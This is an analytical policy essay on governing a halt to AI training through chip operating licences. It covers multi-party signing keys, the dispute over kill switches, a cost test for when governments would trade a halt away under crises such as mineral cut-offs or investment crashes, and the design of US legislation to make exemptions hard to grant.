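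The usual remedy is to divide the power to sign among several holders. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) described chips that would run a job only if every party had signed it, but called the idea speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme circumstances. A system can also require signatures from only *m* of the *n* holders.

Renewal fails when fewer than *m* holders sign, so *n* − *m* + 1 holders can force a stop by refusing. With five holders, the possibilities are:

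| Signatures needed to renew | Refusals needed to force a stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 |

The two numbers in each row add up to six, one more than the number of holders, so no choice of *m* makes both exemptions and forced stops difficult. If renewal takes four signatures, a company seeking an exemption has to persuade four holders, but any two can halt everything by refusing to sign. If it takes two signatures, four holders have to refuse before anything stops, but the company has to persuade only two. These numbers apply only if the holders are independent, and five agencies that answer to the same president amount to one holder.

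A minority that can force a stop can also demand concessions for not doing so. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that if every holder had to agree, any one of them could do this by refusing to sign. The danger would be greatest if the refusing state had secretly found a way to run its own chips without permission, because its refusal would then disable only its rivals' chips. Beijing used its rare-earth licences similarly in 2025, but car factories had some stocks of magnets to fall back on, whereas a data centre has no reserve once its licences run out.

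### Different rules for different decisions

The designer can ease this problem by setting different rules for ordinary renewals, exemptions and emergency stops. *International Security Applications* suggests requiring all the holders to sign a change to the rules, but letting a majority extend the existing ones. If the holders disagreed, the chips would keep running under the old rules.

Requiring a company to get all five signatures before training a larger model would protect the halt, while ordinary renewals would let permitted work continue, such as running existing models. A single signatory could still demand a favour in return for approving an exemption, but if the others refused, they would lose only that training run and their data centres would keep running.

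But if governments built the system before deciding on a halt, the same rule would protect unrestricted training, because the holder least worried about AI could block any new limit. Tightening the rules should therefore need fewer signatures than loosening them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends a similar imbalance for a government AI project, in which both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause, but nobody could move to the next stage without first making the case that it was safe. MIRI's draft treaty also separates the two decisions by requiring approval before large training runs start and letting the treaty's technical body pause a run later if monitoring reveals worrying behaviour.

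An emergency stop is difficult to build into the chips because they stop only when their permission to compute isn't renewed. Suppose renewal requires signatures from three of five keyholders, and the designer wants any two of them to be able to stop all the chips. The other three could keep signing. Requiring four signatures would let any two keyholders stop the chips, but it would also let them keep the chips off indefinitely.

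A secure clock in the chip offers a way round this. Ordinary renewals could need four signatures, but a chip that had been without a licence for 14 days could accept three. Any two holders could then stop the chips for two weeks, but would need a third holder to extend the halt. The chips would have to keep accepting three signatures for some months afterwards, or the same two holders could stop them again at the next renewal. Petrie and Aarne want chips that can apply different approval rules to different kinds of update and take other conditions into account. This scheme therefore seems feasible, but nobody has built it. Ansari found no prototype of a system for several parties to control training jointly, and lists the unresponsive key holder among the unsolved problems.

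These separate rules also depend on chips that can distinguish between kinds of work. With a simple on-off licence, a company could obtain an ordinary renewal and then run forbidden training, so inspectors would have to catch the misuse.

Key holders might also sign an exemption in secret. A licence proves that somebody issued it, but Petrie and colleagues note that proving nobody has issued one is harder. BIS's approvals of H200 sales stayed out of public view for months. To prevent secret exemptions, engineers could design chips to reject any licence that is not in a public log.

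### The H20 dispute and the case against kill switches

Governments and Nvidia were already arguing over off-switches in 2025. After Washington agreed that July to license exports of Nvidia's H20 chip, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned the company to explain whether the chip had a backdoor, a hidden way for outsiders to get in, as PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor* reports. Nvidia denied that it did. At the same time, some American lawmakers were pressing Nvidia to build controls into its chips, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*.

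Beijing also told Chinese companies not to buy the H20, citing security. Khawam thinks Beijing more likely wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers and pressure Washington to allow sales of better chips. Its later reluctance to allow H200 imports fits that explanation, and no public evidence of a backdoor in the H20 has emerged. But the accusation that the chip had a backdoor was plausible enough to be useful to Beijing, because members of Congress were openly discussing building such controls into chips.

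Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., answered both governments in an August 2025 post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He argued that a kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and would damage trust in American technology. He compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. He also cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for officials to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and its existence made users less confident in the security of their systems.

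Nvidia's argument about a single point of failure is sound, even though the company profits from selling chips without restrictions. Petrie's thousands of circuits make it harder to run a chip without permission, but they don't protect an honest owner if an attacker disrupts the licensing system or the licensing body abuses its power, because every circuit depends on the same licences. Nvidia also points out that its processors are in medical scanners and air-traffic radar, where a mistaken shutdown could kill people. A halt should therefore cover only specialised data-centre chips.

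The argument is weaker against a switch that everyone knows about. The Clipper chip gave officials access to private messages, whereas an operating licence does not need to reveal anything about what a chip computes. Petrie and colleagues want the FlexHEG design to be open source so that any government can check it for hidden functions. An open design would address the objection about secrecy, but buyers would still depend on whoever signs the licences.

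Some hardware controls might make chips easier to sell. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, argue that chips able to prove how they are used would reduce the security worries that now limit sales. Their argument is plausible for verification, which an owner can refuse, but much less so for a switch that someone else controls. Ansari expects many states to find a remote off-switch unacceptable if one country controls it.

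Buyers' reactions would depend on their alternatives. Companies in the Gulf or South-East Asia might accept a switch controlled by the US for now, because Huawei's chips are slower and scarcer. China would almost certainly refuse, since it has already held back H200s without one. Other governments would have a stronger reason to pay for chips that the US doesn't control, and each new supplier would make a halt harder to enforce. The switch could work well for a few years against countries with no chip industry, but it could also encourage other countries to develop their own chips.

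The trade disputes of 2025 would make the distrust worse. A president with an off-switch could threaten chips that a country had already paid for and was using, whereas an export ban only blocks chips it has not yet received. Foreign buyers would want proof that the US government could not do this alone. If the US held one of five keys and renewing permission to compute took four signatures, it could not shut down a foreign data centre or exempt an American company from a halt by itself.

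## Estimating whether a government would trade the halt away in a crisis

Governments could agree to relax a halt even if the signing key were divided, and in the first years one government would probably hold most of the power to do so. A designer needs to estimate how that government would behave under pressure. Washington's record of trading away technology controls is a starting point, but a halt would differ from an export control in ways that could make a trade more or less likely. A more useful approach is to work out which conditions would have to hold for a government to give up the halt, then check whether particular crises would meet them.

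### Promises a government will want to break

A policy that is best when a government announces it may no longer be best when the time comes to carry it out. Economists call this time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a government that does not want anyone to build houses on a flood plain, because it would then have to pay for dams to protect them. The government announces that it will never build dams there. People build the houses anyway, since they know that once families live there, the government will prefer paying for dams to letting the houses flood.

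In their model, people act in period 1 knowing that the government will choose a policy in period 2. Let x₁ and x₂ be people's decisions in the two periods, π₂ the later policy and S the welfare of society. The best policy that the government could bind itself to in advance satisfies:

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ + (∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0

The term beginning with ∂x₁/∂π₂ measures how the expected policy changes what people do beforehand, and how much that change matters to society. By period 2 people have already acted, so a government that waits until then to choose its policy leaves this term out and arrives at a different policy.

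Even a government that cares about the whole future will build dams to protect houses on a flood plain, because nothing makes it consider that people built there expecting the dams. So electing wiser leaders would not be enough to protect a halt. If AI companies or foreign governments expect that pressure will get them an exemption, they have a reason to create that pressure.

A government can avoid this problem if it can make its promise credible in advance. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, or forfeit $5,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who knows about the bet has to accept $16,000 or lose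 the sale. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled seeing this during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. One of his examples is a president whose negotiating position is fixed by law, when Congress clearly will not meet in time to change it.

Schelling also explained how commitments fail. The seller can pay the third party to cancel the bet, though this is harder if the buyer has bet with many people. The other side may never learn of the commitment, or may have made an incompatible one of its own, and then both lose. An opponent can also give the committed side an excuse to concede, by reinterpreting the promise so that the concession doesn't seem to break it. A company that wanted an exemption from a halt might describe a forbidden training run as safety research or maintenance of an existing model.

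### A test for relaxing the halt

The holder of a halt relaxes it when:

offer > expected harm + cost of breaking the commitment

The offer is everything the holder gains by relaxing the halt, compared with the best it could do with the halt in place. It can include money, minerals or relief from a threat. The expected harm is the harm the holder believes will follow, which may be far less than the true harm. The penalty for breaking the commitment includes lost votes, lawsuits, allies who leave the halt and rivals who stop believing later promises.

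The numbers in this example are illustrative. A foreign government cuts off mineral exports to the state enforcing the halt and offers to resume them if its own developers get an exemption. Refusing would cost the enforcing state $300 billion in lost production. Its officials think the exemption would add one percentage point to the chance of a disaster costing $20 trillion, an expected harm of $200 billion. They estimate that breaking the commitment would cost another $50 billion. The exemption's total expected cost of $250 billion is less than the cost of refusing, so they relax the halt.

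| Situation ($ billion) | Offer | Expected harm | Cost of breaking | Officials' choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insulation | 300 | 200 | 50 | Relax |
| Stockpiles prevent half the lost production | 150 | 200 | 50 | Keep |
| Independent experts persuade officials that the added risk is two points | 300 | 400 | 50 | Keep |
| Congress must vote, and allies would leave | 300 | 200 | 150 | Keep |
| Other keyholders must agree, and there is a 40 per cent chance that they will | 120 | 80 | 50 | Keep |
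| Congress must vote and allies would leave, but officials count only half the harm | 300 | 100 | 150 | Relax |

When other keyholders must agree, the expected value of the offer and the expected harm both fall because the deal may not go through, but officials suffer the political damage of trying either way. In the last row, officials give the harm less weight because most of it would come after they left office, and this is enough to cancel the protection gained by requiring Congress and the allies to agree.

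The example also contains a time inconsistency. Once the cut-off starts, keeping the halt costs the state $300 billion and relaxing it costs $250 billion, so officials relax it. But if the foreign government had expected them to keep the halt, it would have had little reason to cut off supply, and without a cut-off the state would have lost nothing.

Commitment can increase a state's losses, because a foreign government may misjudge it or cut off minerals for some other reason. The state then loses $300 billion, instead of the $250 billion it would lose without the commitment. With these numbers, a commitment is worth making if it prevents more than one in six of the cut-offs that would otherwise happen. That threshold is low, but defenders of flexible controls have a fair point that if the threats would come anyway, being unable to back down only adds to a government's losses.

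Some people, including MIRI's researchers, would estimate the harm from trading the halt away to be so high that no offer could outweigh it. Officials who believed this would hardly need insulation from such offers, so the designer has to plan for officials who don't.

### A cut-off of critical minerals

A rare-earth cutoff is the best-documented kind of crisis, because Washington eased technology controls in 2025 partly to restore rare-earth supplies. The International Energy Agency's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* estimates that $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China would be at risk if Beijing implemented its rare-earth controls in full, with potential direct losses of more than $1.5 trillion in the United States. At that rate, the $300 billion in the example equals about ten weeks of US losses.

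Beijing would more likely delay some licences than refuse them all, so the offer in a real dispute could be much smaller. It could also be larger once the shortage affected prices and jobs. *Rare earths, hard choices* notes that the few existing studies generally do not capture the full economic effect, notably on inflation.

Reducing the offer would be cheap by comparison. Global Trade Review's *Rare earths need financing overhaul as China threat looms* reports an IEA estimate that meeting demand for rare earths from outside China would take $60 billion of investment over ten years, about 4 per cent of one year's potential American losses. But mines and factories take years to build. According to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment*, planned refineries could process only about two-thirds of the rare earths it expects from mines by 2035, and planned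 magnet production amounts to a third. If a halt began in the next few years, the offer would remain large for most of a decade.

Beijing would also have to want the exemption enough to accept the consequences of cutting off minerals. The Straits Times notes that Xi has a reason to keep relations with Washington stable before a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027. If China had joined the halt, an exemption for its developers would probably lead American companies to demand one too. A minerals cut-off is therefore most dangerous to a halt that the United States imposes on China without Beijing's agreement.

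### A crash in AI investment

The sums at stake in AI investment are now comparable to those in a minerals cut-off. The analysts TrendForce forecast that nine American and Chinese cloud companies will make capital investments of $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Goldman Sachs expects $1.2 trillion in 2027 from the five largest American cloud companies, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026). The bank's strategists think these companies will need about $300 billion a year in AI revenue to break even. Gibson (2026), in *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*, describes similar research by S&P Global Ratings. The forecasts overlap, so adding them together would count some investments twice.

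A halt on training would not destroy all of this investment, because companies could still earn money by running existing models on the same hardware. But if the five American companies cancelled a quarter of what Goldman expects them to spend in 2027, their suppliers would lose $300 billion of orders. Falling share prices and unpaid debts could make the damage much worse.

In this crisis the enforcing state would be rescuing its own companies, lenders and pension funds, so no foreign government would have to offer it anything. A reputation for firmness would not prevent a market crash, though it may deter a rival. The flood plain example still fits almost exactly. Companies that expect exemptions will keep building training clusters, and the government will then face pressure to grant exemptions because leaving the clusters idle would cause losses. If companies believed the halt would hold,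 they would build less, or build for other uses. Delay makes the problem worse, since TrendForce expects investment to grow by 60 per cent between 2026 and 2027.

In a crash, a treasury can lend to troubled companies or spend more, and the central bank can cut interest rates. None of these measures requires more AI training, so the government would gain from relaxing the halt only whatever that added to them. The halt would be in most danger if investors blamed it for the crash, because a president could then reverse it in an afternoon and point to rising share prices the next morning.

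### A military confrontation

In a confrontation with another great power, a government might exempt its own AI project while keeping everyone else's stopped. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, asked three experts about the H200 decision in December 2025. One of them, Michael Horowitz, wrote in *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China* that commercial competition over AI would be a marathon but that military competition could peak sooner. He noted that many American military leaders believe Xi Jinping wants the capacity to invade Taiwan by 2027, though it is unclear whether Xi intends to invade.

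Every part of the test could favour an exemption here. The government would gain a better chance of avoiding defeat. Officials might see little harm in a project they controlled, or think it made the country safer because they suspected the enemy of training in secret. If they classified the project, they would face almost no consequences for breaking the commitment while the project stayed secret.

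The US government already restrains AI companies in one field while seeking access for itself. In 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking agency, asked AI companies to pause research that could help break encryption. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story, cites two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such research. They also said the agency was considering a rule that would give it a first look at any significant findings. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models without publicity, "like a secret regulatory regime". Officials could presumably also exempt a model from restrictions in secret.

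If officials could verify that the rival's chips were idle, they would have less to fear from keeping the halt and be less tempted to trade it away. But a war would probably end inspections just when both sides most needed them, and war is probably the crisis that a halt is least likely to survive.

### A serious AI incident

If an AI system killed many people, or nearly did, officials would expect more harm from further training. They might then refuse an offer they would have accepted a month earlier. The pause in cryptography research is mild evidence for this. Unreleased models had helped researchers find weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and the NSA apparently persuaded three leading companies to stop this valuable research. Reuters' sources said Anthropic had been holding back since October and Google had effectively stopped in November. Sam Altman, OpenAI's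 chief executive, said the government was right to make such decisions. VandeHei was less sure that every company had paused.

The companies were soon arguing against a slowdown. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that "American labs are not the only research labs" and that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. *消息称美国国家安全局拟对 AI 密码学研究实施大范围限制* (杨, 2026) reports a similar objection from the security expert Christopher Soghoian and cites an estimate that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. Anthropic's pause of nearly two months would be about two-thirds of that lead, although it covered only one field. This is a strong objection to a pause that binds only American companies, but it applies much less to a halt that also binds their rivals.

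Fear also fades after an incident. Suppose an incident doubles the expected harm in the example from $200 billion to $400 billion, and the extra $200 billion then halves every year. After one year, the expected harm plus the cost of breaking the halt is $350 billion, still more than the offer of $300 billion. After two years the total is $300 billion, and any later offer of that size would succeed. Supporters of the halt would have those two years to raise the cost of breaking it, for example by passing a law while the public was still alarmed.

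An incident could also weaken the halt, because officials might decide they need a more capable model to defend the country against the one that caused the damage.

### Is a halt harder to trade than an export control?

When Washington licensed the H200, it kept better chips for American companies, so officials could believe the country would stay ahead. But a government that relaxed a halt would be removing part of its own protection, because an uncontrollable AI system could endanger Americans whether a Chinese or an American company built it. One exemption might also lead other states to resume training. If officials expected the exemption to end the halt and add five percentage points to the chance of disaster, the expected harm in the example would be $1 trillion, more than three times the offer.

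On the other hand, a halt would cost the enforcing state's own companies far more than export controls do. Nvidia's licensed H200 sales to China were tiny compared with the $1.2 trillion that Goldman expects five American companies to invest in 2027. Export controls also have the support of people who want the United States to beat China at AI, and a halt would disappoint many of them. The benefits of a halt would be hard to see, and experts would keep disputing their size.

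The disagreement is largely about whether officials think the danger depends on who builds the system. Officials who think their own developers are careful and the rival's are reckless will see the rival's training as the threat and their own training as the way to counter it, so the shared danger will do little to stop them from trading the halt away.

The chip deals are good evidence that the US government lost little by breaking a commitment. It may lose even less next time, because a government that has lost its reputation for firmness has less to lose by giving in again. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, another expert CFR asked, warned that China was learning that Washington backs down under pressure. The deals are weaker evidence about expected harm, since officials were judging how much an older chip would help a competitor, not whether it would cause a catastrophe.

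### Threatening other countries with a halt

A government could also misuse a halt by threatening to impose it on others unless they make unrelated concessions. The US government did something similar with chip-design software in 2025, and Rhodium Group describes that move as part of a search for more leverage over China's mineral licences.

Schelling analysed threats that their makers would rather not carry out. Such threats work only if the other side believes them, and it often doesn't, because carrying them out would do the threatener too much harm. Operating licences would remove much of that difficulty, because the issuer would only have to stop signing them. Suppose a country would lose $20 billion a month if its data centres stopped, and the issuer wants a tariff concession worth $5 billion. The country would probably give way, and then start looking for chips that nobody else could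 switch off.

Making a halt harder to relax does not prevent this misuse, and letting a few keyholders force a stop could make the misuse easier. Schelling's protection against extortion was to restrict the agenda, because a negotiator with no authority to discuss a subject cannot make concessions on it. Trade negotiators with no authority over the halt could neither sell exemptions nor threaten shutdowns.

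### What would change the estimate

A halt has to survive every crisis, so even a small chance of failure in each one matters. If a serious crisis came once a year and had a 10 per cent chance of ending the halt, the halt would have about a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten years. If each crisis had only a 3 per cent chance of ending it, its chance of lasting ten years would be about 74 per cent. Both figures assume the crises are independent, which is optimistic because one exemption makes the next easier to grant.

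Several developments over the next few years would be informative.

| Observation | What it would change or reveal | Chance of a trade |
|---|---|---|
| New rare-earth refineries and magnet factories open outside China | Smaller offer | Lower |
| Companies borrow more to build AI data centres | Larger offer in a crash | Higher |
| Officials publicly accept that their own developers' models could cause a disaster | Greater expected harm | Lower |
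| Washington restores the Affiliates Rule in January 2027 despite Chinese objections | Higher cost of breaking commitments | Lower |
| Washington eases the November data-centre rule in return for trade concessions | Lower cost of breaking commitments | Higher |
| Journalists discover a secret exemption for a government project | Officials expected little cost | Higher |

The cryptography pause may be the most useful case to watch, because it restrains American companies and not only their foreign customers. Reuters reported on the pause on 6 December but could not establish whether the NSA's proposals would become formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to stronger encryption in the first half of 2027. If the NSA eased its restrictions after most of the internet had also moved to stronger encryption, it would be responding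 to a smaller danger. But if it eased them earlier because Chinese developers were catching up, a halt that bound only American companies would probably be lifted for the same reason.

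## Writing a statute that is hard to trade away

In the minerals example, officials kept the halt when relaxing it required a vote in Congress and would have lost them allies. A statute passed before any crisis can require that vote, which would stop a president from relaxing the halt alone, within days and for undisclosed reasons. It cannot make a halt permanent, because a later Congress can repeal any law by an ordinary majority with the president's signature. The choices in this section assume American law because American companies own most of the chips.

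### Who may relax the halt

The Commerce Department licenses exports, but it also promotes them and answers to the president. A drafter who wanted more independence might assign halts to a commission of experts whom the president could dismiss only for misconduct or neglect. The Supreme Court upheld that arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1935. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, without alleging misconduct or neglect. The court let him keep her out of office while it considered *Trump v. Slaughter*, and at the hearing that December most of the justices seemed inclined to side with him. A drafter should therefore assume that a president can dismiss whoever runs the halt.

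A president gains less by dismissing commissioners if the dismissals leave nobody able to approve an exemption. Suppose an exemption needs the votes of four of five Senate-confirmed commissioners. A president who dismissed two could get no exemptions until the Senate confirmed replacements, because the law on acting officials does not cover independent boards of this kind. The National Labor Relations Board lost its quorum after a dismissal in January 2025 and could not decide cases for most of the year. Licence renewals should not need four votes, or a president could shut down every licensed data centre by dismissing two people. Career staff could renew existing licences on unchanged terms.

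Congress could also use the Government Accountability Office, its own audit agency, whose head the president cannot dismiss. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot give that official executive powers. The office could therefore hold a copy of the chip register and report on exemptions, but could not grant or refuse them.

### What officials must find first

The AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress a say over chip licences, has the most detailed list of required findings. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, offered a version for the defence bill in June 2026. His version would require BIS to certify that the buyer does not and will not support a hostile country's military, intelligence or surveillance work. BIS would also have to certify that the sale would not reduce the supply of chips to Americans, erode the US lead in installed computing power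 or harm national security. Congress would receive the analysis behind each finding.

BIS could meet all these requirements without mentioning the 25 per cent charge, because the text does not require it to disclose what anyone is getting in return. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress could legislate on how far revenue or ownership stakes in companies should count in export decisions. A halt statute should require the official to list every payment, concession or promise connected with the exemption, including any from another government.

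Officials who want to approve something will usually find that it is safe, so a finding is more credible if a different body has to sign it. Findings also go out of date, so an exemption should lapse when one of its findings stops being true. For example, the Pentagon added some of the Chinese companies in the licensing records to its list of military companies only after BIS had approved their purchases, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

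### Whose consent

A statute cannot let either house of Congress cancel an exemption by majority vote, although that would be the simplest check. The Supreme Court ruled this out in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983. Jagdish Rai Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and immigration officials suspended his deportation. The House reversed their decision under a law that gave either house the power to do so. The court held that this vote changed Chadha's legal rights and was therefore legislation, which both houses must pass and the president must have a chance to veto.

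That leaves three lawful ways to involve Congress. Under notice and disapproval, officials notify Congress of an exemption, which takes effect after a waiting period unless Congress passes a joint resolution against it. Under prior approval, an exemption takes effect only if Congress passes a joint resolution approving it. Under mandatory denial, officials may not grant exemptions, so anyone who wants one has to get the law changed.

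| Rule | If Congress does nothing | Votes that keep the restriction when the president wants to relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and disapproval | The exemption takes effect | 290 representatives and 67 senators |
| Prior approval | The restriction stays | 218 representatives or 51 senators |
| Mandatory denial | The restriction stays | 218 representatives or 41 senators |

These numbers assume that everyone votes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. If the statute guarantees a vote, relaxing the restriction takes fewer votes under prior approval than under mandatory denial, because 41 senators can block a bill without that guarantee by refusing to end debate.

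Suppose 260 representatives and 60 senators oppose an exemption. Under notice and disapproval, they pass a resolution, the president vetoes it, and they fall short of the two-thirds needed to override, by 30 votes in the House and seven in the Senate. Under prior approval, the opponents in either house could defeat the exemption on their own.

The United States has used notice and disapproval for major arms sales since 1976, under the Arms Export Control Act. The State Department must normally notify Congress 30 days before approving a sale. Khawam reports that members have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval and that none has blocked a sale. Congress came closest in 1986, when the Senate fell one vote short of overriding Ronald Reagan's veto of a resolution against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia.

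The count understates Congress's influence, because most of the bargaining happens before the formal notice. The department tells the relevant committees about a planned sale in confidence, typically 20 to 40 days before the notice. If a committee's chair or senior minority-party member objects, the department usually waits. Reagan dropped shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from the 1986 sale to save the rest. But these objections have no legal force. In February 2025 the Trump administration ignored one and went ahead with $8 billion of sales to Israel. Khawam doubts that informal consultation would work for chips while the administration opposes the policy behind it.

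The arms law also lets a president skip the review by declaring an emergency. In May 2019 the Trump administration did this for 22 arms deals worth about $8 billion with Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan, citing the threat from Iran. Both houses passed resolutions against some of the sales, Trump vetoed them, and the Senate fell well short of the votes needed to override the vetoes.

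Two laws on sanctions required similar reviews. The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015 barred President Obama from lifting sanctions while Congress studied the nuclear deal. Majorities in both houses opposed the deal, but it went ahead because only 58 senators voted to end debate on a resolution of disapproval, two short of the number required. In 2017 the House voted 419 to 3 and the Senate 98 to 2 to require a review before a president could ease important sanctions on Russia. When the Treasury proposed in late 2018 to lift sanctions on the aluminium company Rusal, the House voted 362 to 53 against. The Senate fell three votes short of ending debate, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in January 2019.

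A halt statute could include the freeze during review that both laws contain. The Russia law also requires a president who plans a significant change of policy to explain why the government imposed the sanctions. A halt statute could similarly require an official who wants to relax the halt to describe the original danger and show what has reduced it.

Prior approval is the better rule for exemptions from a halt because it doesn't depend on Congress acting in time. Each house can use its own rules to avoid even a guaranteed vote. In March 2025, the House decided that the remaining days of its session would not count toward a deadline that could have forced a vote on Trump's tariffs. A similar move would let an exemption take effect under notice and disapproval, but the halt would stay in place under prior approval.

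### The two tiers of the AI OVERWATCH Act

The AI OVERWATCH Act would make licence denial mandatory for the best chips and require notice for older ones. Under Mast's text, BIS would have to refuse every licence to send China, Russia and several other countries a data-centre chip that scores 21,000 or more on BIS's measure of speed. The H200 scores about 15,800 and AMD's MI325X about 20,900, while Nvidia's main Blackwell chips score far higher. To stop companies from designing new chips to fit under the limit, the ban also covers any that first went on sale after 1 January 2026 and score at least 4,800. The bill has no emergency waiver, which Khawam finds defensible because no plausible emergency would require sending advanced chips to an adversary.

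Each sale of older chips such as the H200 would need its own licence, the certifications and a 30-day wait, or 60 days in summer. Congress could block a sale by enacting a joint resolution within 30 days, but that would be very hard. A president can hold a bill for ten days, not counting Sundays, before vetoing it, so Congress would have to pass the resolution within about 18 days to have any chance of overriding a veto in time. The text includes no fast-track procedure, so opponents in the Senate could use up those days in debate.

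The text would also cancel existing licences and freeze new ones until 14 days after the Commerce Department sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race with China. An administration that wanted to resume sales could end the freeze by submitting the strategy.

Summaries of the act disagree, partly because its sponsors kept changing it. In March the Congressional Research Service said the House bill required Congress to approve each licence in advance. According to Khawam, the version that the House committee passed in January by 42 votes to 2 only let Congress disapprove licences. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced in April, kept the 30-day wait but left out the joint resolution. In July its sponsor got a version into the Senate's defence bill, and *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) describes an 18-month ban on the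 best chips. Faisal described the version that negotiators had agreed on by early December.

| Version | Best chips | Older chips such as the H200 |
|---|---|---|
| House committee, January 2026 | No licences | 30 days' notice; Congress may block a sale |
| Senate bill, April 2026 | No licences | Certification and a 30-day wait |
| Mast's text, June 2026 | No licences | Certification; Congress has 30 days to block a sale |
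| Senate defence bill, July 2026 | No licences for 18 months | Certification before approval |
| Negotiated version, December 2026 | No licences for at least 18 months | Congress has 30 days to block a sale |

The 18-month limit matters because Trump could wait for the ban to lapse and then offer Blackwell chips to Beijing. If the ban became law in December 2026 and ran for the minimum period, it would expire around June 2028, about seven months before his term ends.

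A halt could adopt the two tiers by banning the largest training runs outright and letting officials license smaller ones. It should not copy the part of Mast's text that would let approved American cloud companies send chips to most countries without a licence. That provision makes sense in a contest with China, but in a halt it would exempt some of the companies with the most computing power.

### Getting the law through Congress

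Members of Congress attach chip bills to the annual defence authorisation act because Congress has passed that act every year for more than half a century. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the bill because he wanted its defence spending.

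A provision can also be dropped before the president has a chance to veto it. The GAIN AI Act of 2025 would have put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones. The text in the Congressional Record (2025) would also have made it US policy to deny export licences for the most powerful chips, those scoring 4,800 or more. The Senate passed the act as part of its defence bill that October. Negotiators dropped it from the final bill in December, after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia, and within days Trump announced the H200 sales. At the December 2026 hearing, Banks told Jensen Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the act. Banks's office says the administration put the act's core principles into the January rule on the H200, but BIS can change that rule without asking Congress.

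The House passed its defence bill on 22 July 2026, largely along party lines, MeriTalk reported. Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the Senate's version a week earlier over its cost and the war with Iran. By then, senior senators had put three chip measures into a package of agreed changes, according to a news report republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks as *Tech* (2026). These were the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act on tracking, and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. American Compass, a conservative think tank, and two other groups urged House leaders to accept them. American Compass noted that the House committee had passed the Chip Security Act 42–0 and the MATCH Act 36–8.

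Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last the negotiators needed and that they expected to release the final text within days. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65 per cent. The negotiators had already softened the MATCH Act, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing an outright ban.

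Supporters of a halt could use the defence bill too, but negotiators can remove a provision from it without a separate vote. Negotiators could also weaken an existing halt the same way in any later year's bill. A separate law would be harder to pass, but members would be more likely to have to vote openly to repeal it.

### Who may sue

A president can also leave a law in place and decline to enforce it. Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business by 19 January 2025 or have the app banned there, and the Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline. The law allowed one 90-day extension, if a sale was well advanced. Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce it, and kept renewing the order until a sale closed a year later. He also suggested cutting tariffs on China if Beijing approved a sale.

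The law had some effect even without him. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their American app stores for nearly four weeks because they faced penalties of $5,000 per user. They restored it after the attorney general, who alone could seek the penalties, assured them in writing that they were safe. If other people could have sued, that assurance would have protected them much less.

Operating licences would make it harder to relax a halt by doing nothing. If officials ignore the TikTok law, the app keeps running, but a chip would stop when its licence expired unless somebody signed a new one. A president who wanted to relax the halt would have to order the signing, which would leave a record. Older chips without licences would not have this protection.

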